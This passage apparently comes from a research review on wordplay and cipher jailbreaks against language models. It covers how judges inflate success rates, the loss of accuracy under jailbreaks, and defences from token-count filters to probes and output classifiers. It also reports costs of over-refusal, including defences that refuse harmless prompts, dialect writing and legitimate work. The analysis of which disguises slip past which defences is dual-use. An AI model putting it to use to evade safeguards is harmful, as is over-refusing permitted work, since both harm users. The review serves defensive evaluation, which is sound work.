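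Riddles that rely on local knowledge remain much harder. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,191 original riddles from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. The best model answered 79.4% correctly, but no model got more than 22% right in Lumasaba (Uganda) or Mongondow (Indonesia). Translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the gap with communities whose languages are well represented online. The models seem to have lacked knowledge of the cultures as well as the languages, so these results are better evidence about local references than about puns.

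The strongest models can now decode most of the disguises in this report with little trouble, at least when the prompt makes clear that there is something to decode. An unannounced homophone is a different test, because nothing in the prompt indicates that the model should look for one.

### Are larger models better at refusing?

If a model can already decode nearly all disguised requests, more skill can help an attacker only a little, and the success rate should depend mostly on how often the model refuses. Claude Opus 4.8 fits this prediction. It solved half of the cipher puzzles above, which are much harder to read than Base64, yet in Franco's tests no fixed code could have worked on more than about 1% of harmful requests. This is some of the best evidence that a highly skilled model can be hard to fool, but it doesn't show that skill was the reason, because Anthropic may have trained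 the model to refuse those particular codes.

Comparing models by size gives no consistent answer. *SoK: A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Attacks generally succeeded more often on the larger ones. ArtPrompt, which draws the forbidden word with text characters, followed this pattern, but it worked much less often on GPT-4 than on the DeepSeek models.

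The larger DeepSeek models may have been better at reading the drawn word but no better at refusing, as in the first column of success rates in the invented example. As with GPT-4.1 in the puzzle study, GPT-4's low rate could be due to either better refusals or trouble reading the drawings.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found the opposite tendency. Across seven models and several kinds of attack, larger models were somewhat less vulnerable, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success rate (−1 would mean that every larger model was safer than every smaller one). The correlation was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that size doesn't reliably predict resistance. But with only seven models, significance required a correlation of about −0.79, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

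That correlation combines all the attacks, so it can't show how model size affects the success of disguised requests in particular. Disguised requests worked at least sometimes on all seven models, while plain requests never worked on four of them. Even Phi-4-14B, which resisted the other kinds of attack fairly well, sometimes complied with disguised requests.

The choice of judge can also make capability appear to affect how easily a model is fooled. When an automatic judge applied fixed rules, attacks succeeded on 16.8% of prompts with Llama 3 8B and 40.8% with its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. With a judge that assessed the content of the answers, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. A reader who saw only the first result might have concluded that the newer model was far easier to fool.

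Even among one company's models, the more capable one isn't always safer. In the tests of literary rewriting described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 gave unsafe answers more often than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave them slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In principle, this should help against wordplay jailbreaks, because a model that writes "ruolf is flour backwards" has put the forbidden word into plain text before it answers.

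*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that newer models could follow invented codes that older ones could not, and that the newer models still refused harmful requests when they reasoned in plain English.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) measured how much of the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model, concerned safety. The model was given a set of disguised and otherwise modified harmful requests, half of which succeeded. Safety made up 27.9% of the reasoning before a refusal and 15.7% before a successful jailbreak. The paper takes this difference as support for training models to reason more about safety when a prompt is complex, an approach covered later with the other defences.

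The extra safety reasoning is correlated with refusal, but it may be a sign of the refusal rather than its cause. A model already on course to refuse will naturally write about why the request is unsafe.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It found that a model's internal state at the start of its reasoning strongly predicts whether it will refuse, and that the subsequent reasoning often has little influence on the decision. If the same were true of disguised requests, an assistant might be set to answer a question about "ruolf" before it had worked out the word.

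The study didn't test jailbreaks, however, and that could matter. An early decision makes sense for a plain request, which contains everything needed to judge it, but a model has to solve a puzzle before it can identify the request inside. The paper also cites work by Yin and colleagues that suggests refusal can fail later. In many reasoning models with poor safety training, the internal signal for refusal stayed strong through most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer.

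There is also direct evidence that reasoning can make a model less safe. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that almost all the models it compared were easier to jailbreak with their reasoning mode on than off. It found the same with proprietary models, using attacks that had already succeeded on open ones. These results concern jailbreaks in general, and reasoning might have a different effect on a request that the model first has to decode. WordGame provides slight evidence that it might not, since asking models to write out their reasoning about the clues raised the attack's success rate on all four models.

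### Skill and refusal training change together

None of these studies varies a model's skill at wordplay while holding its refusal training fixed. When researchers compare a small model with a large one, or an old model with a new one, the models usually differ in refusal training too. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B come from different companies, so the gap between them in the puzzle tests can't be attributed to skill alone.

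Two experiments come fairly close to separating a model's skill from its training. Huang and colleagues made a code harder for the same model, which changed how well it could decode without changing its training. But a harder code also looks less like ordinary English, which could weaken refusals whatever the model's skill. Switching a model's reasoning on and off, as *The Cost of Thinking* did, can also change how well it solves problems without changing its training. This is probably the cleaner comparison, but developers may have trained a model to refuse more reliably in one mode than in the other.

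## How much of the reported success is usable harmful help?

The share of answers that give usable harmful help is often much lower than the reported success rate, which can include answers that misinterpret the disguised request, go off topic or get the facts wrong. The gap is largest for translation into rare languages and for difficult codes on weaker models. It is probably small when the disguise hides only a word or two.

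### Four choices behind a success rate

The same jailbreak on the same model can have different success rates depending on which harmful requests researchers test, how many tries they allow, which judge they use, and where they set the threshold for success.

AdvBench may be less varied than its 520 requests suggest. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. PUZZLED used the whole set, so a disguise that works on that one subject can count as 24 successes in its results.

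Extra tries can make a weak jailbreak look strong. AutoBreach's transfer tests allowed ten tries. If each try independently had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automatic judging system wrongly counted as successes 2.3% of the answers that people had labelled as failures. If such mistakes were independent, ten tries per request would produce a reported success rate of about 21% even for a model that never helped. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain requests, so the reported rate would be inflated less.

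Comparisons between jailbreaks are fair only if each gets a similar number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes comparing the best of 392 tries with a single try, and likens it to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing the number of tries can reverse which jailbreak does better. On the older model Vicuna, a method that rewrites requests beat the story-based DeepInception by 32 percentage points. When they allowed DeepInception five answers instead of one and cut the rewriting method from five searches to one, DeepInception won by 50 points.

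Papers also tend to report the settings that worked best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that even papers that test several settings, such as the bijection study, rarely report which requests each setting worked on. If two versions of a code each work on five out of ten requests, an attacker who uses both could succeed on between five and ten.

Whether a borderline answer counts as a success can depend on the threshold. An answer that gets the middle rating for both of StrongREJECT's qualities scores exactly 0.5. Angell and colleagues counted this as a success in their transfer study, but Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5.

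### Why disguise makes judging harder

The simplest automatic judge searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as a success. Suppose a user asks the baking assistant how much "ruolf" goes into a loaf of bread.

| Answer | Refusal phrase? | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruolf is flour spelled backwards." | No | No |
| "Ruolf is a kind of yeast. Use 10 grams." | No | No |
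| "Use 50 grams of ruolf." | No | No, the amount is far too small |
| "smarg 005" | No | Yes, if the user reads it backwards |
| "Use 500 grams of ruolf." | No | Yes |

A phrase check counts all five answers as successes. A judge that reads them has to decode "ruolf" to reject the one about yeast, and needs some knowledge of baking to reject the one that says 50 grams. It could also miss the help in "smarg 005".

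Nguyen and colleagues measured how far judges can disagree. They tested eight jailbreaks on three open models with 50 requests per model, which gave 150 cases per jailbreak. For translation into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, a phrase check counted 144 successes (96.0%), a trained classifier 94 (62.7%), and a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions 4 (2.7%). Translation had the highest success rate of the eight jailbreaks under the phrase check and the lowest under the StrongREJECT-style judge.

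The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, where the StrongREJECT-style judge counted 56, so it wasn't simply the more lenient of the two. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to settle these disagreements. For translation, though, the low figure fits the earlier example, in which most of Vicuna's answers only translated the request back into English.

### Willing but less able

Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ratings. Five labellers rated answers from four models to 60 harmful requests, sent with 17 jailbreaks, and the researchers used the median rating of each answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, a phrase check scored the 1,361 answers 0.48 too high on average. A GPT-4 judge from earlier research scored them 0.21 too high, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 too low. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, had an average error of about 0.01.

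A weak answer can mean that the model was still partly refusing, or that the jailbreak made it less able. To separate these two causes, Souly and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, each under 37 different jailbreaks, to Dolphin, a model already trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin would answer anyway, a jailbreak could affect only the quality of its answers. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions with the same jailbreaks applied.

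In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers. Souly and colleagues noticed this drop in quality especially with unusual encodings. The 37 jailbreaks included Base64, ROT13, missing vowels and translation, but no puns or homophones.

Part of this pattern may come from measuring refusals by checking responses for certain phrases. A model confused by a disguise produces few refusal phrases and poor answers, even if it would have refused had it understood the request. The experiments show that disguises can reduce a model's ability, but they are weaker evidence that the most confusing disguises made the models willing to help.

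### The jailbreak tax

A score for how convincing an answer sounds can't fully solve the problem of the 50 grams, because the judge may not know that the amount is wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse biology or mathematics questions, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers.

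They created the refusals with a system prompt or extra training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead relied on its existing refusal training and reworded arithmetic problems to mention weapons or drugs. They kept only problems the model could still solve when the rewording used odd but harmless items, such as unicorns, so that the rewording itself wouldn't explain a wrong answer.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

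tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak. Refusals are excluded from the accuracy figure, so a jailbreak can work often and still have a high tax. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Repeated rewriting with PAIR had a tax of up to 91% on these problems, which leaves about 8% of the answers correct. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced the model's accuracy very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to over 99% of the reworded problems, but some of the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by as much as 26%.

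Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. The only disguise they tested was translation, into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili, and with it Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems. PAIR reduced accuracy much more without encoding the request, possibly because rewriting a question can change its meaning.

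The best evidence on coded requests is *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by four researchers at Anthropic. Of the 28 jailbreaks it tests, 19 use ciphers. Averaged over five sets of biology and other science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when reasoning at maximum effort.

Decoding explains much of the difference. In a check of answers from three Claude models, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt also tended to reduce accuracy more. Accuracy fell more on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8% across all models) than on those that mostly tested recall (12.0%).

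These results seem to conflict with those of Nikolić and colleagues, who found roughly the same loss of accuracy on Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The choice of jailbreaks may explain the difference. A stronger model can decode a cipher that a weaker one can't, but it can't recover information that a rewrite has removed. The Anthropic researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. They tested harmless questions on one company's models, so the loss on harmful requests could differ.

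### Judging only the part that answers

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, tried to make judges less easily distracted by everything else in an answer. JailMeter splits the answer into pieces and keeps those that bear on the original request. Two language-model agents then rate the selection for relevance and conciseness, and another revises it for as long as this number keeps rising, up to a fixed number of rounds:

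quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

Here β sets the penalty for unnecessary text. If the baking assistant explains a pun, describes the history of milling and then gives the answer "500 grams", the final judge should receive only that quantity and the original question about flour.

The researchers sent 60 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini using 11 jailbreaks and labelled 330 answers that contained no refusal phrase. Only 73 of those answers (22%) were complete and based on a correct reading of the request. The table shows how many successes different judges would have reported, calculated from their published precision and recall.

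| Judge | Successes among the 330 answers |
|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase check | 330 (100%) |
| JailbreakRadar | 305 (92%) |
| HarmBench, using a prompted model | 112 (34%) |
| JailMeter | 74 (22%) |
| Human labels | 73 (22%) |
| StrongREJECT | about 26 (8%) |

Some of this spread comes from different definitions. JailbreakRadar counts partial help or a stated willingness to help as success, while the human labelers counted only complete answers. Partial instructions for something dangerous could still be harmful, so 22% isn't the only defensible figure.

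JailMeter was 97.27% accurate, compared with 87.88% for its final judge alone. A judge that called every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time, so JailMeter's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The team that reported the result also built both the judge and the test.

An independent retest by Mu (2026), *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, was less favourable to JailMeter. Mu ran six judges on the same 330 answers and on 400 from another collection. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both. StrongREJECT came second, ahead of JailMeter. StrongREJECT's accuracy on the 330 answers was 93.0%, compared with about 81% in the JailMeter paper, and much of the change is probably because Mu used a different language model as the judge. Readers therefore can't tell how reliable a success rate is from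 the name of the judging method alone.

Automatic judges can also miss real successes. The system in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people identified. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a person counted 494 successes among 618 answers, while the judges counted 402. The sample was mostly answers on which the judge had been inconsistent or undecided, and only one person labelled it, so it doesn't show how often judges miss successes in general.

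### How far to discount the wordplay results

Reported success rates need different corrections in different studies, and the largest correction is for translation into rare languages. Souly and colleagues retested a published example in which GPT-4 had seemed to answer a dangerous request in Scots Gaelic, a language for which the original paper had reported a 43% success rate. All three new answers were too vague to use.

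For coded requests, how much to correct the reported success rate depends on the model. A weaker model may lose a third of its accuracy or fail to decode the request at all, while the strongest models lose little accuracy. The bijection study needs less correction for judging errors than most because it used human review, but its success rates still reflect repeated tries. Misread puzzles are also less likely to distort the language-game study's results, since it counted unclear answers separately.

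The verse results need caution for another reason, since their judges' standard measured willingness more than usable help.

Models probably lose the least ability on leetspeak, simple letter games and puzzles that hide one word, if they can solve them and answer in ordinary language. The same should apply to homophones, because writing "flower" for "flour" barely lengthens a question, and once the model has understood it, the task is the same. But no one seems to have measured the jailbreak tax for puns or homophones.

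Even an accurate answer may add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A jailbreak's perfect score on their test shows that the model's safeguards failed, but not that the model gave the attacker a dangerous new ability.

### Why a poor answer still matters

An attacker can try several jailbreaks and keep the best answer. Most of the 37 jailbreaks in Souly and colleagues' study scored badly on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, but the best score for each request averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 on all three. Taking the highest score also favours answers the judge overrated, but an attacker who knows the subject could pick out the best answer in a similar way.

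A refusal can also be less dependable than one test suggests. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised requests to Llama 2. Their StrongREJECT-style judge counted no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers each, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent, so the true share may be lower.

Accuracy matters less for some kinds of harm. Instructions with a wrong quantity may be useless, but an abusive message can hurt its target even if every claim in it is false.

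A poor answer also offers no lasting protection, because a more capable model with the same gap in its refusal training might answer well. The Anthropic researchers therefore recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe.

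## Which defences catch disguised requests, and what do they cost?

A developer can try to catch a disguised request before the model reads it, while the model processes it, or after the model has answered. Checks on the answer seem the most promising against wordplay, because a useful answer usually has to state in plain words what was hidden in the request. Researchers have tested many defences on ciphers but hardly any on puns or homophones, so defences against those have to be judged mostly by how they work.

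### Counting characters per token

The cheapest check only counts. A tokenizer has single tokens for common words, but it has to build a cipher out of short fragments. *Broken-Token* turns this difference into a filter:

characters per token = characters in the prompt / tokens in the prompt

The filter blocks a prompt if it averages fewer characters per token than a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. In the paper's example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 in a Caesar cipher (2.1 characters per token).

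The table applies the same threshold to the flour question. The token counts are plausible estimates.

| Prompt | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much flour goes into a loaf of bread? | 41 | 10 | 4.1 | Passes |
| How much flower goes into a loaf of bread? | 42 | 10 | 4.2 | Passes |
| How much ruolf goes into a loaf of bread? | 41 | 12 | 3.4 | Passes |
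| Krz pxfk iorxu jrhv lqwr d ordi ri euhdg? | 41 | 21 | 2.0 | Blocked |

The filter easily catches the full cipher but can't catch the homophone, because "flower" is as common as "flour" and its extra letter makes the prompt look slightly more normal.

The reversed word also passes, because the ordinary words around it keep the average number of characters per token high. *Broken-Token* therefore slides a short window along the prompt and scores each stretch separately. If the first five tokens are "How", " much", " ru", "ol" and "f", they contain 14 characters, or 2.8 per token, and the filter blocks the prompt.

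The researchers tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and on versions of each disguised with a Caesar cipher, leetspeak, reversal, binary code and Base64. Across four tokenizers, the filter separated disguised from ordinary prompts with 99.7–99.9% accuracy. The researchers seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same prompts, so accuracy on new text may be a little lower.

The filter needs no examples of a particular code, so it should also work on unfamiliar codes that break words into fragments. It adds almost no computation, since a model has to split the text into tokens anyway. An older kind of filter measures perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a language model. That requires running a model, and in the paper's tests with three small models, perplexity alone didn't clearly separate disguised prompts from ordinary ones.

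A low number of characters per token doesn't mean that a prompt is harmful. Someone who pastes in a line of Base64 and asks what it says would get the same treatment as an attacker. Plain English can also fall below the threshold. "Is it ok if I go?" has 17 characters and probably seven tokens, or 2.4 characters per token.

### Restating the request

A second kind of input check translates the prompt into plain language. One model changes "ruolf" to "flour" in "How much ruolf goes into a loaf of bread?", so the baking assistant receives the kind of question its refusal training covered.

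Using a model to rewrite requests can work on any disguise that the model understands, including a homophone. It fails if the model leaves "flower" unchanged when the user means "flour". It can also create a forbidden question that nobody asked, for example by changing "Which flower goes with a bread basket?" to "Which flour goes with a bread basket?"

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 63 jailbreak defences and tested 16 of them in the same set-up. They ran nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests for each. Two of the attacks disguise the request. One uses a cipher, and the other, CodeChameleon, enciphers the request and presents it as a programming task. None of the nine attacks uses puns or homophones.

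The table shows nine of the 16 defences. The refusal rates and response times come from a separate collection, XSTest, whose 250 harmless prompts are written to resemble harmful ones.

| Defence | What it does | Cipher succeeds | CodeChameleon succeeds | Average of nine attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 62% | 34% | 8% | 13.6 |
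| Paraphrase | Rewords the prompt | 2% | 0% | 1% | 33% | 41.5 |
| Intention Analysis | Makes the model identify the user's intention first | 0% | 16% | 4% | 32% | 15.7 |
| SmoothLLM | Makes random changes to copies of the prompt | 6% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 59.3 |
| Prompt Guard | Screens the prompt with a classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Self-Reminder | Adds safety instructions | 0% | 18% | 6% | 22% | 14.7 |
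| JBShield | Uses the model's internal representations | 0% | 0% | 4% | 88% | 11.0 |
| SafeProbing | Tests the model's own awareness of harm as it writes | 0% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 15.5 |
| Aligner | Revises unsafe answers with a second model | 0% | 8% | 4% | 16% | 93.5 |
| PARDEN | Asks the model to repeat its answer | 0% | 4% | 5% | 18% | 123.3 |

Rewording stopped more attacks than any other usable defence, but it made the system three times slower and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 8% to 33%. The answers also got worse, with Llama's combined score for relevance, quality and helpfulness falling from 76% to 47%.

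Rewording can also make a harmful request look milder. When Mia and colleagues reworded plain harmful prompts, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% on Llama and from 3.7% to 10.4% on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer small model. A restatement therefore has to preserve the harmful meaning while removing the disguise.

The defences stopped the cipher more often than they stopped CodeChameleon. Fourteen of the 16 reduced the cipher's success rate to zero, but several of those still let CodeChameleon through. SmoothLLM barely affected CodeChameleon. A defence that stops one code may not stop other disguises, just as training on one language game doesn't reliably protect against others.

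Mia and colleagues also ranked the defences by an overall score for safety, usefulness and speed. Using no defence came second on Llama and third on Qwen. That result is little evidence about jailbreaks, because the safety part of the score was based on plain requests, which both models already refused more than 96% of the time.

### Training the model to reason about a policy

Unlike the defences described so far, deliberative alignment changes the model itself. This training method, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, teaches a model to consult a written safety policy in its reasoning before it answers.

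The method has two stages. In the first, developers give a model the policy with each request, and the model writes out how the policy applies. They keep the good examples and use them to train the model to reason the same way without being given the policy. In the second stage, they train the model on more requests, and a judge with access to the policy rewards answers that comply with it.

Suppose the baking assistant's policy forbids help with flour "under any name". If a user asks about "ruolf", the assistant could write that this is "flour" backwards, recall that the policy covers flour, and decline. The policy describes the forbidden subject by its meaning, so the assistant doesn't need a training example for each spelling.

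The model still has to interpret the request correctly before it can reason about it. "Ruolf" is obviously odd, but a model might see no need to decode a question about "flower". The studies covered earlier also left it unclear how much a model's reasoning affects its decision to refuse.

Current models still use this approach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reasoning helps its models follow specific guidelines and resist attempts to bypass safety rules. OpenAI also trained Astra on adversarial prompts, but doesn't report how much each kind of training contributed. The reasoning requires extra computation, even for harmless requests.

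Self-Reminder is a related defence with much less overhead, since it only adds safety instructions to the prompt. In tests by Mia and colleagues, it stopped the cipher completely and reduced CodeChameleon's success rate from 62% to 18%, with almost no delay. It also increased refusals of harmless prompts, from 8% to 22% on Llama and from 2.4% to 4.8% on Qwen.

### Reading the model's internal state

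A model has to decode "ruolf" before it can give the amount to use, so its internal representation should at some point contain information about flour, even though the prompt never mentions the word. A detector that reads this representation can use the model's decoding instead of solving the puzzle itself.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, built a detector for each layer of a model. It compresses the layer's representation x into 20 numbers and turns them into a probability that the prompt is a jailbreak:

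z = Wᵀx

p = σ(w · z + b)

W does the compressing, w and b are the classifier's learned weights, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, as in the preference loss. If p is above 0.7, the model skips that layer.

The researchers tested layer skipping on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its refusal training, so that no other safeguard could account for the results. Skipping whole layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention part of each layer stopped 61 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 8 harmless prompts.

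Kadali and Papalexakis counted a jailbreak as stopped even if the model's answer was truncated, repetitive or incoherent. They also don't report how many of the same 100 jailbreaks succeeded without the defence, so some of the 78 it stopped might have failed anyway.

The test prompts were mostly personas, role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, with no particular focus on wordplay. The classifier learned to separate jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, rather than harmful requests from harmless ones, so it may partly recognize the style of a persona prompt. "How much flower goes into a loaf of bread?" doesn't have that style, and the classifier might well treat it as an ordinary question.

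A false alarm rate of 6% would also be far too high for a popular chatbot. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak. Out of 100,000 requests, the detector would stop 78 of the 100 jailbreaks but disrupt about 5,990 of the 99,900 harmless requests, or 77 for every jailbreak stopped. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would disrupt about 100 harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses that lower rate. It tests linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4. These probes compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation. The researchers adjusted each system in the comparison so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This makes the comparison fair because a detector can always catch more jailbreaks by refusing more of everything.

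The best probe was nearly as robust as separate classifiers built from small language models. It also takes much less computation, because the protected model has already produced the numbers the probe uses.

Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better still, because the two tended to make different mistakes. The share of jailbreaks that gets past both is:

missed by both = missed by the first × share of those also missed by the second

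If two defences each miss 20% of jailbreaks, only 4% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 20% do when they miss exactly the same ones.

This difference could help most with wordplay. A small separate classifier may not decode "ruolf", while the probe can use a stronger model's interpretation. But the researchers trained the probe to reproduce another classifier's judgements, so it could miss some of the same requests. The simple classifiers that picked out respelled Hindi and English prompts in Llama's middle layers are slight evidence in favour of probes.

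### Judging the answer

An output classifier judges what the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, which starts with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permitted kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate many training examples. The researchers vary these and add many harmless ones to reduce false alarms, then train one classifier on prompts and another on answers.

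An output classifier checks an answer while the model is writing it and can stop it partway through. If a baking assistant isn't allowed to discuss flour, the classifier can catch "Use 500 grams of flour" whether the user disguised the word as "flower", "ruolf" or a riddle about a miller.

This depends on how the answer refers to the forbidden subject:

| Answer to the disguised question | Judging the answer alone | Judging the question and answer together |
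|---|---|---|
| "Use 500 grams of flour." | Catches it | Catches it |
| "Use 500 grams." | Can't tell what the 500 grams refers to | Catches it if the classifier understands the question |
| "smarg 005" | Catches it only by decoding the answer | Also has to decode the answer |

The third case shows why an input classifier is still useful. *Constitutional Classifiers* uses one partly to block prompts that try to get around the output classifier, and an instruction to reply in code may be easy to spot even if the question is not. The second case shows the value of an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. All the systems in the 0.1% comparison were exchange classifiers.

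Codes can defeat a capable judge. In the study of invented codes, other copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed most of the harmful conversations they checked. A homophone should be much easier to catch, because the answer would normally be in ordinary English and would make little sense if "flower" meant a plant. This prediction is based on how the classifier works rather than on a test.

Running a separate language model over every conversation adds a lot of computation, so newer systems check in two stages. A cheap classifier screens everything, and an expensive one examines only what the first flags:

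average added cost = cost of the cheap check + share flagged × cost of the expensive check

If the first classifier uses 1% as much computation as the chatbot, the second uses 50%, and the second runs only on the 4% of conversations that the first flags, together they add an average of 3% to the chatbot's computation. Running the second classifier only on flagged conversations saves computation, but it never examines a disguised request that the first one misses.

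OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier flags conversations about biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then checks them against a detailed policy. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal activity. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until another check either blocks it or lets it continue.

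These monitors cover only the two subject areas, so a disguised request for something else, such as an abusive message, has to get past Astra's own refusal training but not the monitors.

Checking the final answer can also be too late if the model can act, because it may already have taken a harmful step. Mia and colleagues tested TRACE, an attack that splits a harmful goal into smaller tasks, on a system that could plan and use tools. Only 12% of the final answers were harmful, but 91% of the plans were unsafe. Adding a self-evaluation step reduced harmful answers to zero, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe.

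Attackers who learn how any of these defences work can often adapt to them, which is one reason that developers combine several.

### The cost to people who write differently

A filter's false alarm rate can be low on average but much higher for particular groups. If 1% of users write in a dialect, and a filter refuses 10% of their harmless messages but none from other users, the overall rate is only 0.1%.

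Token counting is the riskiest defence for these users. Tokenizers have single tokens for common standard spellings, so dialect spellings, text-message abbreviations and Hindi in Latin letters would probably get lower scores. The filter may flag an innocent message typed in a hurry, such as "Hw mch flr 4 a loaf", as coded text.

*Broken-Token* found a serious problem of this kind with Chinese and Arabic, whose ordinary text also has few characters per token. The proposed solution runs the prompt through GPT-2's older tokenizer and calculates:

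ratio = total length of the tokens, converted back to text separately / length of the prompt

GPT-2's tokenizer often needs several tokens for one Chinese character, and each token turns into at least one character of meaningless text. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, so the resulting text is at least twice as long as the greeting. English and encoded English stay the same length. The filter can use this difference to exempt text in other scripts, but it then misses disguises in those scripts. The exemption also doesn't help with dialect or slang in the Latin alphabet.

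Restating a request plainly has a different drawback, because it can remove what the user is asking about. Someone who wants help with the crossword clue "Bloom reportedly needed for bread" needs the assistant to notice the play on "flower" and "flour". A plain version, such as "What flour do I need for bread?", removes that wordplay.

Classifiers can also flag harmless wordplay as harmful. One stopped Claude Fable 5 from finishing two crosswords, but GPT-4o rarely made this error when judging playful Chinese posts.

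None of the defence studies here measures false refusals separately for dialect, slang or puzzles. WildChat probably contains some of each, but a system can meet a 0.1% target overall while wrongly refusing a small group of prompts much more often. XSTest prompts use words similar to those in harmful requests, which is a different reason for a false refusal.

### Where the leading models stand

The newest models resist known jailbreaks much better than their predecessors, at least in their developers' own tests. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

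The way OpenAI builds such tests may exaggerate the improvement. For its fixed jailbreak tests, it instructed attacking models to get past earlier GPT models, which OpenAI acknowledges lowers the older models' scores. Prompts designed to exploit GPT-5.6 Sol would probably work less well on any other model, even one with no better refusal training.

OpenAI checked whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on. Half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. A separate test used attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models in both. But new attackers can use familiar tricks, so these results don't show how Astra would handle an unfamiliar disguise.

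The remaining failures mean that an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed, although these tests did not include the classifiers that protect Astra in normal use.

Better resistance has come with some extra refusals. On harmful biology requests in the most severe category, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its rate of wrongly refusing harmless biology requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports fewer unnecessary refusals in a broader set of challenging conversations. Both can be true because a developer may make a model stricter about one subject and more relaxed about others.

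OpenAI warns that the external checks may also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, sometimes including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Anthropic's recent models show that stronger refusals don't always require refusing more legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, gave harmless responses to a high share of harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, however, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. These results may not apply to the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

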